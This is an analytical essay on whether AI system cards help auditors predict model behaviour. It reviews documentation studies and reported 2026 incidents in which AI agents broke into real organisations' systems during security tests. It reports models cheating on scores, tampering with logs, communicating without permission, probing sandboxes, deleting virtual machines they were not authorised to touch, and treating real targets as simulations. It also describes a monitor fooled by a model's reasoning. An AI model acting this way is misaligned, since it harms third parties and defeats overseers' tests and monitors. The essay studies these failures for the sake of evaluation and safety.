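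But the card's central table already paired risks with measures, so its readers could get a fairly good rating by picking two rows and turning them into sentences. Participants couldn't paste text into their emails, but they could retype it. Readers of the report had to find the same pairs themselves. Part of the improvement may therefore be due only to the card's layout resembling the marking scheme.

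The number of arguments in each email gives this suspicion some support. Developers made an average of 3.53 arguments with the card and 2.61 without it, while members of the public made 2.34 with it and 1.57 without. Compliance experts, the group most like auditors, made 3.26 with it and 2.95 without, an effect size of only 0.18. Yet the ratings of their emails rose by 1.28 points. Most of that gain must have come from something other than extra arguments, such as clearer writing or a better match between risks and remedies.

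The study's question also had no right answer. Emails for and against adoption got almost identical average ratings, 3.01 and 3.00. That suits a measure of how well people argue, since a reasonable person could take either side on face recognition at the till, but the ratings can't show whether the card helped anybody reach a better decision. Of the four tests of understanding, this experiment measured one part of the last, whether readers can give reasons for a decision. It barely touched on noticing omissions, and it didn't ask participants to compare systems or predict what one would do.

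Two other features limit what the experiment shows about system cards. The people who rated the emails had helped design the card. They agreed 85% of the time and didn't know which document each writer had read, but they could have guessed when an email echoed the card's phrasing. More importantly, each "full" report fits on one page. Participants took less than ten minutes on average to read it and write an email, whereas an average system card takes about two hours just to read. The experiment compared two ways of laying out a page of information, so it supports good layout more strongly than leaving information out.

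Bogucka and colleagues say that cards shouldn't replace detailed reports where a company has to prove that it complies with a rule. Some participants agreed. A developer who read the card worried that "there may be something missing in the big picture", and a compliance expert preferred the report because it allowed a thorough analysis.

The experiment would be much more informative if the researchers put one decisive fact in both documents, for example that the face recognition system wrongly charges one customer in 200, and counted how many readers mentioned it. They could also leave the error rate out of both documents and count how many readers ask for it. Both tests would have a right answer, and the results wouldn't depend on how well people write.

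### Documents that feel clear

In *Effectiveness and Information Quality Perception of an AI Model Card* (2023), Vanessa Bracamonte and colleagues asked people without technical expertise for their opinions of model cards of different lengths. According to the summary by Bogucka and colleagues, readers considered the longer cards harder to understand, but the short card made the AI seem slightly less trustworthy.

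These are impressions, so the study measured none of the four abilities. A reader can find a card clear and still misjudge the system, particularly if the card is clear because it leaves out complications. The small loss of trust is hard to interpret for the same reason. People may have sensibly trusted the system less because they noticed how little the short card told them, or they may simply associate length with diligence, in which case a developer could win their trust by adding pages. To distinguish these explanations, a researcher would have to vary the system's reliability and see whether readers' trust changed accordingly.

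Interviews can reveal misreadings that a questionnaire would miss. In *Bridging the Communication Gap*, Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 people about labels for AI models that imitate the EU's energy labels for washing machines and fridges. Participants ranged from a student with no practical experience of AI to three people who had trained and deployed models extensively. Fourteen were men, and five had previously worked with at least one of the researchers.

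Each label graded an image-classification model overall on a coloured scale and used coloured icons to show its energy use, accuracy, speed and robustness. Interviewees saw one label, then a second for a different model, and explained what they understood from them. Later they looked at other descriptions of the first model, including its research paper, a model card, a blog article and a table of benchmark results.

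Most of them liked the labels, and the researchers counted more than 50 remarks about how labels would help with decisions. They also recorded a good deal of confusion:

- The overall grade caused confusion in 20 remarks. One interviewee wanted to know how much weight accuracy and power consumption had in it.
- Robustness caused confusion in 18 remarks. On these labels it meant resistance to small, deliberate changes in an image, but one interviewee took it to mean that the model seldom hallucinates.
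- Accuracy caused confusion in 15 remarks.
- The colours and the relative scoring behind them caused confusion in 14 remarks. One person asked what green meant for him, and another noticed that the icons were coloured only when the second label appeared.

The figures are counts of remarks, so one puzzled person could account for several. They are still relevant to whether non-specialists can understand a profile or a grade. Readers can see from the colour whether a model is better or worse than others, but not whether it is good enough for a particular job. A familiar name such as "robustness" can mislead them more than an unfamiliar term, because they think they already know what it means.

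The labels also affected what people talked about. When interviewees described what they needed from AI in general, their comments on performance were mostly about the quality of its results. With the labels in front of them, they mentioned energy use as often as accuracy, 20 times each. Fischer and colleagues conclude that labels can nudge people towards sustainability. The interviewers had asked interviewees to rate the importance of the properties on the labels, so some of this shift would have happened anyway. But if the effect is real, it would work for any property, so whoever chooses what goes on a label also influences what its readers consider important.

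Several interviewees liked the idea of setting the weights themselves. One said that if he knew what his boss wanted, he would enter those priorities and produce the matching label. That could help fit a score to a buyer's needs, or it could serve to justify a choice someone has already made.

A software developer said that the label was easier to understand than any of the other formats, and that he could probably understand an AI much better after reading a paper about it. His first comment was about understanding the document, and his second was about understanding the system. Auditors need to understand the system, but Bracamonte's participants rated the documents.

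The interviews come closest to testing whether people can compare models, because participants looked at two labels side by side, but nobody scored their answers, and the models did a single, well-known task. The misreadings are good evidence that people who work with AI make such mistakes, but we can't tell from 16 volunteers how often.

### Cards that readers can experiment with

If readers misunderstand a word such as "robustness", one remedy is to let them try the model. In *Interactive Model Cards*, Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues (2022) designed a card for a small language model that labels sentences as positive or negative. Readers could type their own sentences, upload data to compare with the data behind the model, or see how well the model did on a group of cases they chose. This is direct access on a very small scale, since readers can test cases that the developer never considered.

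The researchers interviewed 30 people in two stages. Ten were experts in machine learning, language processing, ethics or auditing, and the other 20 were analysts who used such models at work without formal training in them. The experts described their thoughts as they looked at mock-ups of a standard card, a report with results for different groups of sentences, and the interactive card. Only six of the experts already knew what a model card was.

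Some experts doubted that extra features would help people who didn't know what to look for. A doctoral student who worked on auditing pointed out that people without training in machine learning may not know which questions to ask about a model or its data. An ethics specialist wanted the card to explain why a result mattered, since definitions alone wouldn't be much use. Another participant had trouble finding which parts of the card were interactive. The experts asked for prompts, such as suggestions about which groups to examine first.

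Crisan and colleagues conclude from both stages that interactive features can help untrained analysts if the design guides them. They also hope that experimenting with a model will encourage what they call productive scepticism. People tend to trust automated systems too much, and seeing a model fail on their own sentence may correct this better than reading that it sometimes fails.

This is plausible, but the interviews didn't measure anyone's understanding, and the experts were guessing when they described what a non-expert would need. An interactive card would be very useful for measuring prediction, the first of the four abilities. A reader could write "The film was not bad at all", guess whether the model would label it positive, and check. Comparing the accuracy of twenty guesses made before reading the card with twenty made after would show how much the reader had learned from it.

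The method would be harder to use for an agent that works for hours on a company's files, because checking each guess would take a long and expensive run. The model in the study was also easy to describe. Even so, the designers weren't sure how much of the older models' documentation to include in the card, because their model was a specialised version of a compressed version of an older one.

### Detailed cards and downloads

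In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) report a field study of what people on the model-sharing site Hugging Face did after a model's documentation improved. They also analysed 32,111 model cards from the site. In October 2022, about 43% of the site's 74,970 models had a card, and those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads.

Most of the cards were short and patchy. The average card had 191 words, or 521 among the 100 most downloaded models. While 74.3% of the cards had a section on training, only 17.4% discussed limitations and 15.4% described an evaluation. Model cards were invented mainly to report separate results for different groups, but the evaluation sections tended to give only averages for a whole test.

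Popular models could have better cards because documentation attracts users, or because popular models come from organisations with the time to write it. To test the first explanation, Liang and colleagues chose 42 fairly popular models that had no card or one of at most 100 words. One of the researchers, a Hugging Face employee, wrote a detailed card for each. These averaged about 600 words and took 40 minutes to write. The researchers then compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after, and did the same for 92 similar models whose cards they left unchanged.

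| Group | Models | Change in weekly downloads | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| New cards in the week of 7 November 2022 | 26 | +2.2% | −1.5% to +5.9% |
| New cards in the week of 14 November 2022 | 16 | +29.0% | +10.6% to +47.5% |

In the earlier batch, the new cards made no visible difference, since downloads of the comparison models rose by 2.4%. In the later batch, downloads rose by 29.0%, while the comparison models showed no significant change. Liang and colleagues suggest that Thanksgiving may have hidden an effect in the earlier batch, but it fell on 24 November that year, within three weeks of both uploads, so it doesn't explain why the batches differed. The later batch had only 16 models, so one or two that became popular for other reasons could have raised the average a lot. Better cards may increase downloads, but the study doesn't establish by how much.

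Download counts measure how much people use a model, not how well they understand it. The new cards might have helped people understand the models, or they might have made the models look better maintained. Better understanding could even reduce downloads, since a hospital that learns from a card that a model works badly on medical text will choose a different one. The study therefore measured none of the four abilities, though it does show that a person with relevant expertise can write a decent short card in less than an hour.

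### Automated auditors with different briefings

Some auditors are now AI models, which makes it easy to repeat an audit many times and change only what the auditor has read. Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues did this in *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) using Petri, a tool in which one model invents a situation to draw out bad behaviour from a second model. Other models then judge how badly the second model behaved, on a scale from 1 to 10.

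The audits tested coding agents for three behaviours: obeying harmful instructions hidden among harmless ones, endorsing a bad code change under pressure from the user, and reward hacking, here meaning using an unintended workaround to finish an impossible task. Some auditors got no extra material. Others got a real piece of software as inspiration, which earlier research had found to make invented situations more realistic. A third group got a summary of an existing test of similar behaviour and transcripts of the target model taking it.

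The extra material had a very large effect on the scores for reward hacking, but no consistent effect on those for harmful instructions or bad code changes. Each score below is the average of about 20 audits.

| Auditor | Model under audit | No extra material | Real software | Transcripts and test summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.7 | 1.4 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Grok 4.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 6.1 |
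| Grok 4.5 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 3.9 | 1.8 | 7.0 |
| Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.5 | 4.8 | 1.3 | 9.1 |

The same DeepSeek model could therefore seem almost free of reward hacking or highly prone to it, depending on who audited it and what the auditor had read. Across all four pairs, the transcripts and summary multiplied the odds of a higher score by about 25 (95% interval: 12 to 49).

When Slater and colleagues gave auditors the summary of the test without any transcripts, most of the increase remained, so this is weak evidence that detailed records help an auditor understand a model. The summary contained nothing about the model under audit. It described a way to catch cheating models, which is to give them coding tasks they can't complete honestly, and the auditors seem to have used this method. When the researchers used another team's description of reward hacking, the transcripts no longer raised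 the scores.

The real software lowered the scores in both pairs where they had room to fall. A different collection of real software, used with the other team's description, had a similar effect in three of the four pairs. Slater and colleagues suggest that working from existing software may have made the auditors less inventive, or that the models may cheat less when a situation looks real. If the auditors became less inventive, these scores are too low, but if realism reduces cheating, they may be closer to how the model behaves at work.

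A higher score also isn't necessarily more accurate, because the experiment measured how much bad behaviour an auditor could provoke, and nobody knew the true rate. Provoking bad behaviour is related to predicting it, since an auditor who understood a model's habits should be better at finding situations that expose them, but the experiment didn't test prediction directly. The judges were AI models too, and their agreement was only moderate. The researchers couldn't tell whether the auditors used the transcripts they opened.

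With those reservations, the result suggests that a paragraph about a clever test can change what an auditor looks for more than a large collection of results can. That helped here, but it is also a warning for people who write documents for human or automated auditors, because a vivid paragraph about one kind of failure might draw attention away from others.

### Tests with a right answer

Experiments in accounting, health care and computing have come closer to measuring understanding, because the researchers knew which answers were good.

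Financial auditors are the nearest equivalent to AI auditors in another profession. In *Implications of Seemingly Irrelevant Evidence in Audit Judgment* (1992), Karl Hackenbrack asked practising auditors to judge the risk of fraud at hypothetical companies. When he added irrelevant facts to relevant ones, the auditors' judgements became less extreme, which psychologists call the dilution effect.

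Probability theory shows why irrelevant information shouldn't change an auditor's estimate. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 20% chance of fraud, or odds of 1 to 4, and then learns something that is four times as likely if there is fraud as if there isn't. The odds rise to 4 × 1/4, or 1 to 1, which is a 50% chance. Next, the auditor learns that the company has offices in nine cities, which is equally likely either way. The odds should be multiplied by one, so the chance stays at 50%. An auditor who lowers the estimate to 35% has mistakenly treated an irrelevant fact as evidence against fraud.

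Readers of a system card have many chances to make this mistake. If AI auditors react as financial auditors did, the improvements reported elsewhere in the Opus 4.8 card would make them worry less than they should about the repeated attacks that succeeded 57% of the time.

The finding transfers better than most because the participants were professionals doing a version of their own job. The experiment measured their judgement, which is part of reaching a sound decision. The cases were much shorter than a system card, so dilution might be worse in a card, though the extra length might not matter if auditors skip most of it. A larger difference is that Hackenbrack knew which facts were irrelevant, whereas a result in an AI system's documentation that seems irrelevant may later turn out to explain a failure. His experiment is therefore better evidence for separating the important results from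 the rest than for deleting the rest.

In *Less Is More in Presenting Quality Information to Consumers*, Ellen Peters and colleagues (2007) studied how members of the public choose a hospital. They varied the amount and presentation of information about each hospital, then tested how well people understood it and which hospital they chose. People understood more and chose better when they saw only the most relevant information, or when the format made the important figures stand out. The benefit was greatest for people less comfortable with numbers. Expressing results so that a higher number always meant better care also helped.

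These experiments measured two of the four abilities, comparison and sound decisions, using questions that had right answers. The advice about numbers applies directly to system cards, where a high refusal rate may be good but a high attack success rate is bad, and the two sometimes appear on the same page. The case for cutting information transfers less well. Researchers broadly know which facts about a hospital matter to patients, and an ordinary patient is unlikely to need the others, but two firms that buy the same AI model may need different pages of its card. AI auditors are also probably more comfortable with numbers than the people who gained most in these experiments.

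The third study, *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2021), tested how well people could predict a model's estimates and notice its mistakes. Across several experiments, 3,800 participants saw models that estimated the prices of New York flats from either two or eight facts about each flat. Some participants could see how the model calculated its estimate, while others saw only the facts and the result.

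People who could see the workings of the two-fact model were better than people who couldn't at predicting its estimate for a new flat. But they were worse at correcting the estimate when it was much too high for an unusual flat, such as one with a single bedroom and three bathrooms. They seem to have had so much to look at that they paid less attention to the odd flat. When the researchers pointed out what was unusual about it, this disadvantage went away.

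This is the clearest evidence that understanding has separate parts. The same display improved prediction and made it harder to notice an error, so a researcher who had tested only prediction would have called it a success. The result doesn't show that auditors would do better with less information about an AI system. The participants were members of the public doing short online tasks, and they could follow the price model with simple arithmetic. Nobody can follow a large language model that way, and a system card mostly describes the model's behaviour, not its calculations. The remedy probably does transfer. A developer that knows where its model behaves unexpectedly can say so beside the relevant result, instead of expecting readers to work it out from the details.

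### Testing auditors on a system card

None of these studies gave professional auditors a system card for a frontier model and checked what they learned. The compliance experts were the most similar to professional auditors, but they read a page about an imaginary supermarket system. The automated auditors investigated recent models, but they worked from software and test records.

A proper experiment could be small if document format matters as much as it did in the supermarket study. With an effect size of 1.2, close to the figure for compliance experts, a study with 12 auditors reading a full card and 12 reading a short version would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of statistical significance. Detecting an effect of 0.5, which would still be worth knowing about, would take about 64 auditors in each group. If every auditor read a full card for one model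 and a short version for another, about 34 in total might be enough, provided that those who did well on one also tended to do well on the other.

Even 34 auditors is a lot in such a small profession. Each might need a day or two for a 300-page card, and those who have already read the published version would be unsuitable as participants. A developer could avoid the last problem by running the experiment shortly before a release, with auditors who had agreed to keep the contents secret.

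The answer key would be harder to produce. To check an auditor's estimate of how often Mythos 5 would delete folders without permission, someone has to run it on that task many times, in conditions realistic enough to give a meaningful result. An outside researcher with ordinary access could do this for the public version of a model, but only the developer and its embedded evaluators could do it for internal versions or models with their filters off.

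## Whether documented results predict behaviour in use

An auditor can fully understand a card and still be wrong about how the system will behave in use. Tests cover few situations and miss some rare failures, and a model may act differently when it recognises a test. In 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into real organisations' systems during security testing. Both companies had published cards for some of these models, so comparing the cards with the incidents gives a rough idea of how much a careful reader could have foreseen.

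### Situations that nobody tested

Anthropic's models did this during exercises in which a model has to get into a target computer and retrieve a secret. Five conditions tended to occur together: the instructions said the model had no internet access, a configuration error gave it access anyway, the instructions set no limits on where it could look, the intended target was often out of reach, and each run lasted about 10 to 34 hours. In a review published in September, Anthropic admits that it had never tested models on an exercise that gave mixed signs of being real and had no intended solution within its bounds.

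Each condition is fairly ordinary. Five conditions that can each be present or absent make 32 combinations, and a developer that tests a model with none of them and then with each one alone covers only six. A model could pass all six tests and still fail when all five conditions hold.

Small differences between situations can also matter. Anthropic took the records of three real incidents, stopped each just before a harmful step, and had other models choose the next action. Opus 5 avoided the harmful step every time in one case, almost never in another and about half the time in the third, so its average of roughly 50% would poorly predict its behaviour in two of the three. Mythos 5.1 was steadier, avoiding the harmful step in about 75% to 85% of attempts in each case. Both models continued another model's work for only one step, so they might act differently if they started the exercise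 themselves. Predictions from ability profiles had a similar weakness, since they were least accurate on unfamiliar benchmarks.

The software around a model can also make test results too pessimistic. CyberScoop quotes OpenAI's finding that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure can fall more than 100-fold when it runs with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. A tendency that appeared in 50% of test runs might then appear in fewer than 0.5% of runs in the product. OpenAI says only that the tendency "can drop", so the reduction may be much smaller in other cases.

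OpenAI has tried to make some of its tests more like real use. For the GPT-5.6 card, it took past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5, had GPT-5.6 Sol rewrite the final reply in each, and used software to label the new replies. OpenAI forecast that about 8.6 in every 100,000 of Sol's replies would break its harassment policy. To check the method, it repeated the procedure with GPT-5.5 and compared the results with that model's actual rates. The median error was a factor of 1.2. If a forecast of 10 per 100,000 were off by that much, the true rate would be about 8 or about 12.

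This is good evidence that documented results can predict a model's behaviour in ordinary conversations. But the errors tended to be larger for rarer violations, and the sample excluded images and users who don't let OpenAI use their data. OpenAI also couldn't fairly check the forecasts in its GPT-5.5 card, because it had since changed the method. Forecasts about the last reply in a chat are little help in predicting how an agent will behave when it works with tools for many hours.

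### Failures too rare to show up

If a model fails in a share p of cases, its chance of passing all n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives the highest failure rate compatible with passing every test, at 95% confidence. That rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

| Tests without a failure | Highest compatible failure rate | Failures in a million uses |
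|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | up to 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | up to 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | up to 300 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | up to 1 |

A model that passes all 1,000 of its tests might never fail, or it might fail thousands of times once a million people use it.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which a model might have reached the internet. The review found break-ins at real organisations in six runs, or about one in 23,500. A random sample of 1,000 runs would have had only a 4% chance of including any of the six. Anthropic would have had to check about 55,000 runs for a 95% chance.

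The failures were hard to find even afterwards. Anthropic's first search missed a group of transcripts containing a seventh run. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

These calculations are too simple in one respect, because four of the six runs came from the same exercise and hit the same organisation. A failure can be rare overall but common in particular conditions, so the choice of situations to test can matter more to an auditor than the number of tests. Suppose a model fails 8% of the time in a situation that makes up one in 2,000 of its tasks, and never fails otherwise. It would fail in 0.004% of tasks overall, about the rate that Anthropic found. Ten thousand tests of randomly chosen tasks would have a one-in-three chance of revealing the problem, while 40 tests of the dangerous situation would have a 96% chance.

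### Models that recognise a test

The usual worry about evaluation awareness is that a model will behave better when it recognises a test, which would make the documented results too flattering. Anthropic warns that models may do this, but its September experiments suggest a different problem.

Anthropic rebuilt the July situation as a simulation. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. In its written reasoning, Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated in 76% of its harmful runs. In the other 24%, it described the computers as real but the people or organisations it encountered as bots or actors. The two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, took severely harmful actions only after stating that the environment was a simulation.

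The models were right that they were in a simulation, so these rates may exaggerate how often they would do harm in the real world. But Mythos 5 had also taken the real internet for a simulation. A model that misbehaves only in simulations is safe only if it can tell when it is in one. Anthropic suggests that training may make this harder, because many tasks use mock websites and applications, and a model may learn to assume it is in a simulation whenever it is uncertain.

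A model's stated reason may also not be what drives its actions. Anthropic reran Mythos 5 from points in the real incident, giving it stronger evidence that the targets were real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it still took offensive actions until the evidence was unambiguous. It was also more likely to acknowledge possible harm when told that outside observers wouldn't see its answers.

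Opus 4.7, by contrast, had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. In reruns it acted against the company's systems about 69% of the time, and about 67% when Anthropic added further proof that the company was real. A notice that access wasn't permitted cut the rate to 23%, and most of those cases involved only viewing pages or data. An explicit ban in the instructions cut it to zero. A card that reported only how often Opus 4.7 recognised a test would therefore have omitted the most important factor in this case, whether the model believed it had permission.

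### The models behind the 2026 incidents

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the main attacker in July was Internal Model 1, a research model that OpenAI had never meant to release. GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part, which included copying some private test data into a public dataset. Both models had reduced safeguards. OpenAI (2026) had already stated in a 28 July update that no model planned for upcoming release took part in exploiting Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that another internal model, from the same family as GPT-6 Astra, gained extra access to OpenAI's own systems in a separate test.

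The incidents Anthropic disclosed on 30 July involved three models, and it added a fourth in September. All ran without the filters Anthropic applies to its released products.

| Model | Part in the incidents | Public card before the first disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Internal Model 1, OpenAI | Led the attack on Hugging Face | None |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI | Smaller part in the same attack | Preview card of 26 June, full card of 9 July |
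| Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic | Attacked one real company in four runs | Yes |
| Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic | Published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems | Card of 9 June |
| Internal research model, Anthropic | Broke into another company's systems, then stopped | None |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic | Broke into a third party's system in January | Card for the finished model |

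Neither internal research model had a public card, although one of them led the largest attack. Someone who had read everything OpenAI published would have known nothing specific about that model. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI will now apply its own safety benchmarks to models it doesn't release. This should help its staff, but it will help outsiders only if the company publishes the results.

The table also shows why the incidents aren't a clean test of Anthropic's cards. The Opus 4.6 incident happened in January, before Anthropic released the model in February. The company already had evidence of the behaviour in its files when it published the card, but nobody had noticed it, so even a perfect reader couldn't have learned about the behaviour from the card.

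### What the cards had said

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) opens with the five most important things to know. The first begins with cybersecurity and states that Sol couldn't carry out complete attacks on well-defended targets by itself. It then warns that GPT-5.6 has "a greater tendency than GPT-5.5 to go beyond the user's intent", for instance by taking actions that the user hadn't asked for, although the rates were low. The full card repeats this warning in the first of six points. Because the warning in the summary follows the cybersecurity finding and concerns coding rather than hacking, a hurried reader might find the paragraph reassuring.

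In one case described in Section 7.2, a user allowed Sol to delete three virtual machines, which are computers simulated in software. When Sol couldn't find them, it chose three others without asking, shut down programs running on them and removed working files. It later acknowledged that this might have destroyed unsaved work. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* quotes OpenAI's explanation that Sol could be "overly persistent in pursuit of user goals".

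Careful readers, including Mowshowitz, noticed the coding results. He reported that Micah Carroll of OpenAI also found them concerning. METR published its findings about Sol's cheating on the same day as the preview card.

OpenAI had a more specific warning from its own systems. Also on 26 June, agents in its research environment gained administrator access to one of its internal services. A team at OpenAI had seen agents communicating without permission and reaching the internet in late May. According to OpenAI, the leaders who responded to a related security incident on 5 July didn't see the significance of this. The company restarted its cybersecurity tests, and the attack on Hugging Face followed within days.

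Anthropic's earlier cards had described milder forms of the behaviour behind its incidents. Anthropic cites Claude Fable 5, which found excuses for fixing prices in a simulated business after previously calling the practice unethical, and Claude Mythos Preview, which took reckless actions such as searching for users' credentials. Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5, so the price-fixing result was also a warning about Mythos 5. The card for those two models described reckless actions too, but in its alignment chapter Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment "very low". That rating may have been right, because the break-ins weren't catastrophic, but on its own it gave readers little reason to expect them.

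### What the investigations found

OpenAI identified four patterns that contributed to the Hugging Face attack: cheating to get a better score, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without permission, and taking on other agents' goals. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved correctly. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the attack. OpenAI found that complex cheating and unauthorised communication had become more common during a training run that contributed to Internal Model 1.

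Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report on six days of work at OpenAI's offices for METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. According to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), the agents found a way to cheat on the whole test within four hours, then spent days trying to get the scoring software to accept it. They also tried to tamper with logs. The investigators counted about 1,200 agents exchanging messages and roughly 700 taking part in the attack on Hugging Face, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

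OpenAI focused more on the agents' search for solutions online, and the outside investigators focused more on the agents' attempts to fool the scorer. The two accounts are compatible, since OpenAI also found that many agents kept going after they had the correct answer because they expected the scorer to reject it. The scorer didn't run the check they feared, so the extra effort didn't improve their scores. METR's finding in June that Sol cheated unusually often was a better guide to this behaviour than OpenAI's broader warning about overstepping, but neither suggested that hundreds of agents would work together.

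Anthropic changed its assessment of its own incidents. In July, it described them as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had wrongly been told they had no internet access. It was also encouraged that its newest model stopped after recognising that its target was real.

By September, Anthropic had concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence selectively to justify continuing. It conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on what they said. The fact that the internal model had stopped also looked much less encouraging, because when Anthropic reran it from that point, it stopped in only about 5.5% of attempts.

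The two companies' findings overlap most on persistence. In both sets of incidents, models that couldn't complete a task properly went outside its bounds, and the evidence suggested that this began with the assigned test. The main difference is that Anthropic's models worked alone. Anthropic found no attempts to hide evidence in its incidents, though METR had not yet completed an independent investigation of them.

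### The UK AI Security Institute's results

UK AISI had a similar incident between 25 and 28 July. In 10 of 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise, agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol with its cyber-misuse filters switched off. AISI's technical paper, quoted by Willison, describes the attempts as unsuccessful and reports no known real-world harm. The paper also refers to two exercises rather than one, and says it is unclear how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people.

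This makes it harder to attribute Mythos 5's behaviour entirely to the set-up of one company's tests. But the models may have had different numbers of runs, and one run could include several actions, so the counts don't show that Mythos 5 was between eight and nine times as likely as Sol to behave this way.

In September, AISI reported on tests run entirely in simulation. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Astra, with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off, completed unrequested attacks on out-of-scope targets in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol.

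The order had been the opposite in OpenAI's own test, where Sol often attacked the surrounding systems and Astra never did. Both results can be right, because the tests used different situations and AISI counted only completed attacks. If both models attempted an attack in 30% of runs, and Astra nearly always succeeded while Sol succeeded a fifth of the time, the rates of completed attacks would be close to AISI's. Still, an auditor who had only OpenAI's test would probably have expected Sol to have the higher rate.

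### Buried warnings or missed behaviour

One interpretation is that the warnings were hard to find, and that people would have taken them seriously in shorter or better organised documents. This fits Anthropic's cards fairly well, since a story about price-fixing in a simulated business is easy to miss in 317 pages. It fits OpenAI's card less well, because the warning was in the first item of the opening list, although OpenAI could have stated it separately and explained what it might mean for a hacking test.

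The tests may instead have missed the behaviour, in which case even a better summary of the results would have given the wrong impression. Anthropic's admission that its pre-release audits gave no warning of misalignment this severe supports this reading. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5. One was trained on early forms of tasks meant to teach a model to respect boundaries, for example by rewarding it for giving up on an impossible task. The other was trained without them, and staff found it much more usable. Alignment tests showed only a small difference between the two, within the variation Anthropic had seen before, so it chose the more usable one. Anthropic now thinks that leaving those tasks out was a mistake and probably made Mythos 5 less aligned.

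Documents can also give the wrong impression of how well safeguards work. Anthropic's August risk report describes a monitor that flagged only about 1% of the model's actions when Anthropic tested it on the record of the Mythos 5 incident. The model's written reasoning had led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. By contrast, Fable 5's cyber filters would have blocked all three July incidents, so a customer using Fable 5 had more protection than the incidents alone suggest.

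The tests' failure to catch the behaviour explains more of what happened. In early July, an attentive reader of the GPT-5.6 card and METR's post could have predicted that Sol would sometimes break rules to finish a difficult task, but could not reasonably have predicted a week-long attack by hundreds of agents, led by a model that neither document covered. An auditor with access to OpenAI's internal records would have had a better chance of predicting it, because those records already contained early signs of the communication and internet use.

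### Warnings that came to nothing

After an incident, it is easy to find a sentence in the documentation that seems to have predicted it, so a fair check also has to count similar warnings that weren't followed by one. Anthropic's September review makes a rough check possible because it includes two new tests on eight models, some of which had no disclosed incident. One was a hacking exercise with no solution inside the permitted area. The other was ordinary coding work that the model couldn't complete without probing or breaking out of its sandbox.

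| Model | Severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Attempt to leave the sandbox | Disclosed incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% | Yes, an early version |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% | No |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% | Yes |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% | No |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | Yes |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% | No |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | No |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | No |

Mythos 5 stands out in the hacking exercise, but the other two models with incidents scored lower than four of the five without. An auditor using this test to decide which models to investigate would have looked at Opus 4.8 second and reached Opus 4.7 sixth. The sandbox test separates the groups better, with averages of about 54% for models with incidents and 29% for the rest. Even so, the highest rate belongs to Sonnet 4.6, which had no disclosed incident. (Anthropic's caption for these results wrongly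 names Mythos 5 as the model most likely to try to leave.)

These comparisons are weak evidence against the tests. A model could have an incident only if someone ran it in a faulty set-up, and the models probably didn't have equal exposure. Anthropic released Opus 5 on 24 July, the day after it stopped all its cyber evaluations, and released Mythos 5.1 in September, so their clean records mean little. The tests also came after the incidents and imitated them, so Mythos 5's high score in the hacking exercise is less useful as a prediction.

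Anthropic also built a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack, and none of the eight models carried it out. However, a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained in environments that encouraged cheating carried it out in 38% of runs. This suggests that auditors should ask whether training rewarded cheating, as well as how often the finished model misbehaved. OpenAI's finding that complex cheating increased during training also supports this, although neither result proves that rewarding cheating in training caused the July attack.

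To find out how much weight such warnings deserve, someone would have to list every comparable warning published before July 2026, without knowing what happened next, and then count how many preceded an incident. If three out of 40 did, the rate would be 7.5%. That would be too low to justify predicting a break-in, but high enough to justify checking that a test environment had no internet connection.
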